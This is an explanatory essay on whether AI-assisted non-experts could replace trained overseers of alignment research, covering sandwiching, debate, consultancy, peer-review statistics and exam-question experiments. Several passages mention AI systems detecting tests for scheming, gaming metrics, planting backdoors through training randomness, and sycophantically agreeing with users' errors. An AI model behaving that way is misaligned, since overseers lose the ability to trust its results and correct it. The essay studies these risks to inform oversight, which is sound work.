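# Whether AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers of alignment research

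## What replacing trained overseers would mean

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. It concerns what a system tries to do, not how capable the system is or how good its goal is. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an April 2026 news article in Transformer, gives the example of an aligned system that runs a massive phishing attack because a scammer asked for one. Researchers study failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on a particular system, such as auditing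 its training data.

Until recently people did nearly all of this themselves, but AI companies now want AI systems to take over much of it. In 2023 a team at OpenAI, since disbanded, set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, reasoning that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI saw strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That goal is for AI research in general, but if AI systems speed up the development of their successors while safety work continues at human speed, safety work falls behind. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic gave this as its reason for automating alignment research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong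 post, even calls such automation the AI labs' main alignment strategy.

### The overseer's job

Someone still has to judge the work AI systems produce. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how that job might change. Early on, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and pull the evidence together. Later, the agents also invent metrics and propose new lines of research, and people's role becomes more like that of a funding body reviewing its grant holders' work.

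At both stages the overseer chooses directions, checks single results and judges what the results add up to.

Choosing directions includes choosing what to measure. An agent can keep raising a score, but someone has to decide whether the score is worth raising. Cotton-Barratt says that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and groups it with the conceptual work that is harder to automate because nothing gives a verifiable signal of progress.

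Checking a single result means asking whether the experiment measured the right thing, whether the agent gamed the metric, and whether the finding would hold outside the experimental set-up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can see. The problem takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer who does not know that models may behave differently when they detect a test has no reason to check the file name.

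The last part of the job ends with the overseer judging, from a whole body of evidence, how likely a model is to be safe to deploy. This overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every result is sound. For instance, the overseer might count ten studies that share one doubtful assumption as ten separate reasons for confidence.

How much training an overseer needs depends on the task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack them, so competent judges may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everybody can recognise a photograph of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, even among experts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century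 physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether that does not exist. They also describe tasks in between, which a specialist can judge well but an outsider cannot. On these tasks, an experimenter can check the outsider's verdict against the specialist's.

Few people can do the whole job. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety staff at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The count is rough because it relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work at some 70 organisations, with an intuitive guess for each. One commenter, noting that past figures kept moving upward, suggested that the true number could be 50–100% higher, or up to 1,200. Not all of these people could direct a research programme, and organisations find senior people hardest to hire. The same analysis fits a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate, 600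 people would become a little under 1,000 by March 2028, OpenAI's date for its automated researcher.

A company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computers allow, so judgement may soon be the scarce resource. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an experiment with such agents, similarly concludes that the core bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with experiments to evaluating them.

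A trained overseer is a person who knows enough about alignment research to direct it and judge its results without AI help. An assisted non-expert lacks that knowledge and judges the same work with help from an AI system. The substitution claim is that assisted non-experts can judge alignment research well enough to replace trained overseers. People find it plausible mainly because judging work often seems easier than producing it. If the claim is true, a careful person with no background in the field could become an overseer, and most of the shortage of overseers would go away. If it is false, the number of trained overseers limits how much automated alignment research anyone can sensibly rely on.

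### Supervising work one cannot judge alone

The claim that AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers is part of the wider study of scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not judge unaided. For example, a manager who cannot program might accept or reject software written by one AI system after a second has pointed out its bugs. These methods matter most for systems that outperform every human expert, but they are hard to test on such systems because nobody would be able to tell whether the supervision had worked.

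*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes an approach called sandwiching. It uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another, and tests whether the less capable group, working with the model, can reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of the post's examples, specialists first train a model to answer long questions in economics or physics. People who know very little about the subject then try to reach the same quality by some process of their own.

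*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an experimental design with three roles. The non-experts mean well and understand the task, but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model has most of that knowledge, but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts can judge the work properly, but take no part until the end. The non-experts may not ask them anything or read what they have already written. In an illustration borrowed from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

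The non-experts keep working until they are satisfied. The experts get involved only after that, when they score the outcome. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the process. Bowman and colleagues hope that such cycles will eventually yield a technique good enough that "we will no longer need the experts", even for systems that outperform the best experts. But experts have to certify the technique before anyone can dispense with them, and they can only certify it on tasks they can judge well themselves.

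Experimenters often leave the experts out and use questions with known answers, as Bowman and colleagues did when they had people answer exam questions with a chat assistant. This saves a lot of money, but it doesn't measure how well an expert would have done on the same questions under the same conditions.

Sandwiching specifies who takes part and who checks the results, but not how the non-expert and the AI system should work together. Researchers have tried several arrangements.

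The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. It comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge has to follow only the line of argument that the two systems chose to contest, rather than survey every fact about both places. The method depends on an empirical assumption, which Irving and colleagues state openly, that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

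Testing whether the opponent in a debate matters requires a comparison without one. For this, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can only ask questions. They meant this as a worst case of the usual way to train chat assistants, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. That training teaches a model to sound right if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

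In open consultancy, the AI system argues for the answer it prefers rather than one assigned to it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, credit the variant to Roger (2024) and note that Bowman's chat set-up was close to it. Asking an assistant a question and then questioning its reply is much the same, and reading a report by an automated researcher usually is too.

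The difference between assigned and open consultancy affects how to read the results. A judge who always believes an assigned consultant will be right half the time, because the assigned answer is correct half the time, whereas a judge who always believes an open consultant will be right as often as the AI system is, which may be very often. Kenton and colleagues warn that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. When debate beats it, that shows the value of having an opponent, but not that the judge did better than someone who simply accepted the AI system's own answer.

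### Three tests

An experiment on assisted non-experts can support claims of very different strength. In rising order:

1. The assisted non-expert is more accurate than the unassisted one.
2. The assisted non-expert is more accurate than the deference baseline, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the AI system's own answer.
3. The assisted non-expert is as accurate as the expert.

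Assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers only if they match the overseers' performance. Doing better with help than without it is much easier, since a person who copies whatever a decent assistant suggests will manage it. Beating the deference baseline, the score from always accepting the assistant's answer, is more informative because the person must catch some of the assistant's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. Even then, the person and assistant together may perform much worse than a trained overseer.

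How far short? A convenient measure is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

A share of zero means the help made no difference, and a share of one means the assisted non-expert did as well as the expert. The share is negative if the help made the non-expert do worse.

As a made-up example, suppose people judge whether each of 100 alignment experiments is sound. Non-experts on their own get 50 right, no better than tossing a coin. Trained overseers get 90 right. An AI system gets 80 right, and non-experts who discuss the experiments with it get 70. The AI's help therefore closes (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 50%, of the gap between non-experts and trained overseers.

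The non-experts improved a great deal on their unassisted score and closed half the gap. But if they had accepted every one of the AI system's verdicts unread, they would have scored 80 and closed 75% of it. By overruling the assistant, they ended up with ten fewer right answers. Readers can't see this without the AI system's solo score, so that is the first number to look for in any such study.

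Similar-sounding percentages can also measure different things. Anthropic's April experiment used "performance gap recovered", which measures progress from the score of a weak model acting as teacher to the best score its stronger student could reach. The company's August report measured progress toward a theoretical perfect score. If the ceiling in the example above were a perfect score, the same judging performance would give 40% instead of 50%.

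Matching the expert is a harder test than beating the deference baseline only if the AI system is weaker than the expert, as sandwiching requires. If the system in the example got 95 right, a person who accepted everything it said would outscore the trained overseers without judging anything. Matching the expert would then be weak evidence of oversight. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the overseer's job because it counts a harmless slip and a fatal flaw in a deception test as one error each.

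### No experts, or fewer

Bowman and colleagues aim to remove the need for experts. A company short of trained overseers might settle for needing fewer, which is much easier to achieve.

Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 results, 100 of which contain a serious flaw (these numbers are also invented). Assisted non-experts pass 800 and send the 200 they are unsure about to trained overseers. If 80 of the flawed results are among those 200, the overseers can catch most of the flaws while reading a fifth of the results. The non-experts can do this without matching an expert, because they only need to recognize when they can't judge a result reliably. That skill is different from judging results correctly, and accuracy scores alone do not measure it.

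An arrangement like this helps a limited number of trained people oversee more work, but only by changing how individual results are checked. Trained overseers would still choose the research directions and make the overall safety assessment. To replace them entirely, assisted non-experts would have to match them at those fuzzier tasks too.

Twenty flawed results also get through. In most sciences that would be tolerable, since later work tends to expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

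## Whether judging research is easier than doing it

Much of the optimism about automating alignment research rests on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. It was central to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a plan by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They proposed training AI systems to do alignment research and having people review it, because they believed evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. Under the plan, AI systems would eventually do almost all of the thinking.

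The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will become able to produce useful alignment research.
2. Judging a piece of that research takes much less effort than producing it.
3. Help from an AI system makes judging easier still.
4. So people who spend their time judging will end up with more good research than if they had spent it writing their own.

The claim that judging research is easier than doing it compares two tasks for the same person, so it doesn't imply that a non-expert can judge research as well as an expert. Someone who cannot play the violin will find it easier to judge a recital than to give one, but will probably still judge it worse than a violinist would. The conclusion that AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers needs a further premise, that AI help makes judging alignment research so easy that training in the field stops mattering. Leike, Schulman and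 Wu did not claim this, and the reviewers in their plan are "human researchers".

### Leike's case for the slogan

Leike (2022), who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, defended the slogan at greater length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His first examples are formal problems, such as finding a mathematical proof, where a computer can usually check a solution with far less work than it takes to find one. Most computer scientists believe this gap is unavoidable for a large class of problems, which is roughly what the conjecture P ≠ NP means. His everyday examples include sports fans, who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies also assess their employees in much less time than the employees spend working, and if these assessments didn't work at all, promotions and firings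 would be random.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People tend to watch sports they can follow, and computer scientists defined the class NP as problems whose solutions are quick to check, so neither example shows how common tasks that are easy to judge are elsewhere.

Who does the judging also matters. The fans and the phone buyers are non-experts, and they judge well because the fans have a scoreboard and the buyers can try the phone. Leike admits that buyers of nutritional supplements do badly. They can't tell without a laboratory whether a pill contains what the label promises, and the market is full of poor products. He says that non-experts also typically decide which research governments fund, and that a lot of low-quality work gets money. This is the only case on his list in which non-experts judge research.

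Those funders had no AI assistant, but the plan relied on one. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base, with bugs too subtle for a human reader to find reliably. If a second model points to a possible bug, the reader only has to decide whether it is one. OpenAI already had some evidence that this helps. It had trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The effect held even for summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong.

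Leike called this a surprisingly strong result, though he suspected the raters might not have been very careful. He also noted that the task wasn't hard for humans. The comments may therefore have helped people notice things they could have found themselves, which is useful but different from giving them knowledge they lacked.

Leike lists exceptions to the slogan too. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling from the encrypted data that it was a dog is very hard. Two of his exceptions bear directly on alignment research:

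- **Adversarial work.** A malicious AI system can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden flaw that it can exploit later) by controlling nothing except the randomness in training. A reviewer who doesn't know that this is possible will approve the training code.
- **Work without feedback from the world.** Reviewers normally run code to see whether it works. If the code might contain something dangerous, they have to review it before running it, and Leike thinks that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

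He concedes that his examples don't prove the slogan for alignment research, but he thinks they strongly suggest it. He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to solve it alone. This is a good reason not to be completely pessimistic, but the argument is about convincing AI developers, who are hardly laypeople.

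### The peer-review figures

Leike's best evidence about research itself comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2021 its organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees without telling them. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and Leike puts their agreement on the most highly rated papers at 94%. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

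Most of that agreement would have happened by chance. The results that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reported work out as follows:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

On average the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would both accept about 5% of them (0.227²) and both reject about 60% (0.773²), so they would agree about 65% of the time. The real committees agreed 77% of the time. They covered about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

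(77.0 − 64.9) / (100 − 64.9) ≈ 0.34

A committee that rejected every paper would have agreed with a real committee 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the real committees agreed with each other.

The 94% agreement is even weaker evidence. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for the top categories (talks and "spotlights"), and only three papers were on both lists. They agreed on 94.6% of papers only because both left nearly everything out of those categories. Picking the same numbers of papers at random would have given 94.1% agreement. More than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were rejected by the other.

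Leike also compares the committees favourably with the people who rated answers for OpenAI, who agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement was 40–60% of the way from chance to perfect, which is better than the committees did.

Still, the reviews were reasonably informative for 12 hours of reading. A paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one had rejected. Many of the disagreements were also about borderline papers. When the organisers asked the committees' senior members about papers on which they had split, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, though, one committee had missed a serious problem that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof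 or a flaw in the method. An overseer of alignment research would have to catch most problems of that kind.

NeurIPS got a similar result when it ran the experiment in 2014, with two committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another big machine-learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang found no clear trend, and warned that the method tends to count reviewers' influence on each other as agreement about quality.

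Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a much more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. Experts can agree on which work to reject and still disagree about which is best. This matters for automated research, where people may have to pick a few results out of thousands.

The NeurIPS experiment used only expert committees, so it can't show how well careful outsiders would have done, with or without an AI assistant. At most, it shows that trained people can learn something about a paper's quality in a small fraction of the time it took to write. Agreement between committees also doesn't prove that their judgments were accurate, since two committees with the same training can make the same mistake.

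### The ignorant client

The best-known objection to outsourcing alignment research concerns the person who receives the work. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle.

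Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be in the client's position. He imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. The model continues the text as the internet might have continued it. A colleague who can inspect the model's internal workings confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides that they can trust the answer. Every check the team ran found no problem, even though the answer had nothing to do with whether the plan was good. The example is from the era of GPT-3, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

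An ignorant client is quite likely to hire a confident fraud, because telling a fraud from an expert takes some expertise. With AI, the equivalent of hiring is choosing how to prompt or train the model. A non-expert who tries to reward a model for good alignment writing will reward whatever looks good to a non-expert.

The client also doesn't notice the failure, which Wentworth thinks makes the problem much worse. People normally improve a process by seeing what went wrong and fixing it, so repeating the exercise doesn't help if nothing seems to have gone wrong. This challenges Leike, who counted the chance to make small, measurable improvements among his main reasons for optimism.

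Wentworth considers whether a better assistant could make up for the client's ignorance, and answers with a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. Good design can prevent many human errors, but the designer has to know which errors to expect. By the same reasoning, an assistant can keep non-experts from misjudging alignment research only if its designer knows how they will misjudge it.

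That is a strong argument against doing without experts, but a much weaker argument against needing fewer of them. One person who understood the problem came up with the rubber wheel, which then helped every pilot who flew the plane.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to household goods. He says that if he researched almost anything in his home in depth, from the keyboard to the fridge, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects AI-produced alignment work to be bad in the same hidden way. He offers no systematic evidence for this and says in the discussion that testing it would be costly. One commenter who had looked into popular products reported the opposite, mostly finding clever features they had previously missed.

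### When a client can check the work

People often buy expert work they couldn't do themselves, and civilisation would be impossible if those purchases usually went wrong. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 post replied that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. If that were mostly false, people could never use argument to establish which ideas are good, and even a correct solution to the alignment problem would persuade no more people than a wrong one. The reviewer suggested training the AI system to explain its work as well as to produce it, but added that somebody has to know whether the explanations remain reliable when the subject is alignment, and people who know little about alignment can't test that.

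Outsourcing also works when success is easy to recognize. A president who can't design a rocket can tell whether astronauts have landed on the Moon. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the site, but other people can quickly check whether it works.

A site that works may still leak passwords, however. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post described hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Software can in principle prove that the code does what the customer wants and has no security holes, but stating precisely what the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code.

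A good deal depends on how much of alignment research has a visible test of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where the main check is that people think about it. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, and Leike admitted in 2022 that they largely disagree about whether any conceptual piece counts as real progress. Experts therefore have no settled verdict on conceptual research for an assisted non-expert to match.

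Carlsmith also points out that people usually judge research partly by who produced it and how. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Non-experts rely on this kind of information even more. Patients can't assess most treatments, so they trust a doctor's licence, and other doctors decide who gets one. This works very well, but it still depends on experts the patient doesn't see.

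AI assistance should help most where a flaw is hard to find but easy to recognise. A non-expert would see the problem with the file name "scheming_test.py", for example, as soon as an assistant explained it. If assistants reliably pointed out such flaws, the gap between experts and non-experts would shrink a lot.

But the assistant may also report no problems. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay described asking a language model whether a piece of research lacks any key concepts. The commenter can usually check any concept the model lists, but has nothing to check if the answer is that the work looks good. In the commenter's experience, models sometimes give that answer about work with serious confusions in it. Carlsmith replied that other sciences face much the same difficulty, provided the AI system isn't deliberately holding anything back, so there will be strong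 commercial pressure to solve it.

That may be true, but it doesn't make the non-expert as good an overseer as the expert. If the assistant reports no problem, a trained overseer can still look for one, while a non-expert can only decide whether to believe the assistant. The commenter could evidently recognise a missing concept, but a person new to the field might struggle to tell a serious gap from a trivial one even when the assistant lists both.

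Another commenter, under Wentworth's 2024 post, distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer confidently but wrongly accepts. The first kind is fairly safe, because the reviewer can reject the work or ask for an explanation. The commenter thought the second kind is rare when the reviewer is good. An arrangement in which non-experts pass doubtful cases to trained overseers depends on how rare the second kind is when the reviewer is a beginner.

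### A little knowledge

Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the client to learn the subject. He says this tends to "degrade well", meaning that a client who knows more usually does better, even without becoming an expert. In the story about the language model, a boss who had thought about ways an AI system could go wrong other than lying would have been more likely to catch the mistake, though Wentworth doesn't think the odds would be comforting.

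This concession makes the choice between trained overseers and non-experts less stark. If judgement improves steadily with knowledge, a few weeks of study might help a lot, and a company short of overseers could use partly trained people for the easier checks. Experiments are needed to find out where the improvement levels off and how much of it an AI assistant could supply instead.

Wentworth also doubts that even the most skilled people will soon be real experts in aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, because nobody has such a system to learn from. So on the hardest questions, it may not be enough for non-experts to match trained overseers. He still sees a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect that to be the usual result.

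### "Our domain of expertise"

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic than before about automating alignment research. He argues that the goal is to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that this model can then work on aligning its more capable successors. People will be able to oversee such a model, he says, because they can read and understand a human-level researcher's work: "it's our domain of expertise after all".

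"Our" here means alignment researchers. Leike expects oversight to work because the overseers know the field, which non-experts don't. He expects later models to be so capable that people no longer understand what they do on many tasks. Today's methods would then work much less well, and he calls this the hard, unsolved part of alignment. An AI that does alignment research at human level may already be that hard to follow for someone without training in the field. Leike's argument therefore supports oversight by AI-assisted experts, and if anything it counts against replacing them with assisted non-experts.

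He also says his team hasn't "really made much progress" on hard fuzzy tasks, the category in which he puts automated alignment research, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for a good part of 2025. He doesn't know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that improve a model's reasoning don't help.

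Leike doesn't think this has to delay automation. In several areas, he writes, researchers have found ways to measure progress, such as having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving and a third score the result. In other areas, they could write a detailed marking scheme and refine it until it is hard to cheat. Where research taste (the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing) matters, models could try many things, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

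These are sensible ways to save experts' time, but experts still have to write the marking scheme and notice when a model has learned to cheat it. Repeating an experiment is also better at catching chance errors than bad design. If a file name reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming, every run could produce the same reassuring result. A commenter on the essay also warns that closely related models will tend to share their errors.

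In an April post on X about Anthropic's automated researchers, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He gave this as the reason for having the automated researchers work on scalable oversight, since progress there might let them take on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly. If he is right, non-experts would need research taste to judge most alignment research, and nobody has yet shown that an AI assistant can provide it.

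No one seems to argue outright that AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers. Leike and his former colleagues at OpenAI assume that the judges will be researchers, and the reviewer who defended outsourcing against Wentworth conceded that an arbitrary dilettante might get nothing from an arbitrary expert. Bowman and colleagues came closest, but they presented doing without experts as a goal and began with exam questions, a much easier case.

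## Exam questions answered with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, using exam questions and a chat assistant. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Anthropic had trained to give helpful replies. The model would be poor by today's standards, but the experiment required a flawed model.

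The two tasks were MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals, and many require specialist knowledge. QuALITY is a reading test with questions about texts of around 5,000 words. People usually need 15–30 minutes to read one of these texts, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant parts.

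Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. They first answered 100 questions with the assistant, using it however they liked, and then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
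| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people with assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In the "best method", the model reasoned through each question 20 times and answered from the attempt that a second model rated highest.

The assistant's help closed a little over half of the gap between the participants and the experts:

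MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 55%

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 63%

Someone who always accepted the answer from the assistant's best method would have closed only 26% and 41% of the gap on the two tasks. The assisted participants did about ten points better on both, but still fell well short of the experts.

No experts took part, so the expert scores come from other sources. The 90% for MMLU is a guess by the benchmark's creators at how a committee of specialists would do. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from teams of readers with no time limit, so the "experts" there are people who had read the story. Both figures are for groups, so it is arguably fairer to compare them with the votes of four participants, which scored 50% on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. The assistant helped more when people lacked 20 minutes of reading time than when they lacked knowledge, and knowledge is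 what a non-expert judging alignment research lacks.

The averages also leave out two of the ten participants. Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each task for doing too well alone, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They couldn't completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Dropping them made sense because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. Still, finding a more capable person worked better on these tasks than giving an ordinary one an assistant. Each of the two did better alone than the other four participants on the same task did with the assistant, even when those four pooled their answers.

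The samples were small. With 100 questions, a score of around 75% has a standard error of up to four points. A ten-point lead over the model is unlikely to be luck, but estimates of how much of the gap was closed could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

### How participants questioned the assistant

Participants soon learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before they asked for an answer. In one MMLU question, the participant had to give the legal name for a deed restriction that limited a buyer to building single-family homes on plots of at least two acres. The participant had the assistant explain "negative covenant", "affirmative covenant" and the other options one by one, and then asked which one fitted the deed. The assistant correctly picked the negative covenant.

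Participants also cross-examined the assistant. They would ask whether one option was true or false, press a reset button that wiped the assistant's memory of the conversation, ask about the next option, and look for inconsistencies. The reset mattered because the assistant tended not to contradict itself and would build on an early mistake. If participants corrected it, it usually agreed, which helped when they were right, but it also agreed with their misunderstandings.

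On QuALITY, the most reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and then search the story for that quotation. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was. One participant found that on those questions the assistant tended to invent things or rely on very weak hints in the text.

Some of these methods would carry over to alignment research. A non-expert can check whether a log file contains the line that an AI system quotes from it. Cross-examination is less dependable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that looking for contradictions is unlikely to work on a model that is skilled at deception or whose false beliefs are consistent. For example, a model that mistakenly believes that a test for scheming is sound will give the same answer after every reset.

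Unlike overseers, the participants were also shown the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning worked. They don't seem to have learned much from this, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, which is judging whether a method is reliable enough to use without outside confirmation. They also note that multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so the assistant had in effect been trained on the task. New alignment research would resemble its training data much less.

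### Confident mistakes

On MMLU, the assistant raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 54% alone to 80% with the assistant, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On QuALITY, where they could check the assistant's claims against the story, it made them better at judging their own accuracy. Their confidence rose from 38% to 75% and their accuracy from 49% to 77%.

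The pooled answers are more worrying. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The group therefore had maximum confidence in about 16 of its 22 wrong answers.

This counts against the plan in which non-experts pass only doubtful cases to trained overseers. If this group had sent experts the 16 questions it was not fully confident about, the experts would have seen only about six of the 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, they would have seen about three of the 14 mistakes.

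The voting rule was partly to blame because it multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had reached them independently. Four people who were each 80% sure of the same answer therefore counted as almost certain. A stricter rule would have flagged more questions, but it would still have had trouble catching mistakes that all four people picked up from the same assistant.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

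Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found reason to doubt, at least for MMLU, that participants beat the assistant because they were good at judging what it told them. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The difference was larger in a replication that Bowman's team also ran, at 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. If skilled questioning had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often.

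Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may have followed a simple rule of answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the assistant's answer. A pub-quiz team works in much the same way. If one member knows football and the other knows opera, the pair will do better than either would alone. Each needs to know which questions they can answer, but doesn't need to be good at judging the other's answers.

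A rough calculation shows how much this rule could achieve. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, the participant must know about 43% of the answers and get a quarter of the remaining 57% by luck. Now suppose the participant stops guessing and accepts the assistant's answer on that 57%. If the assistant is right 57.2% of the time, the expected score is:

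0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The rule could therefore explain the assistant's whole benefit on MMLU even if no participant caught any of its mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The match is partly a coincidence. The calculation assumes that the assistant does as well on questions the participant can't answer as on the rest. Those questions are probably harder for the assistant too, in which case the participants must have contributed something more. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the participants' actual accuracy. This gap fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that conversation length made no difference on QuALITY, and their view that the rule doesn't explain the results there.

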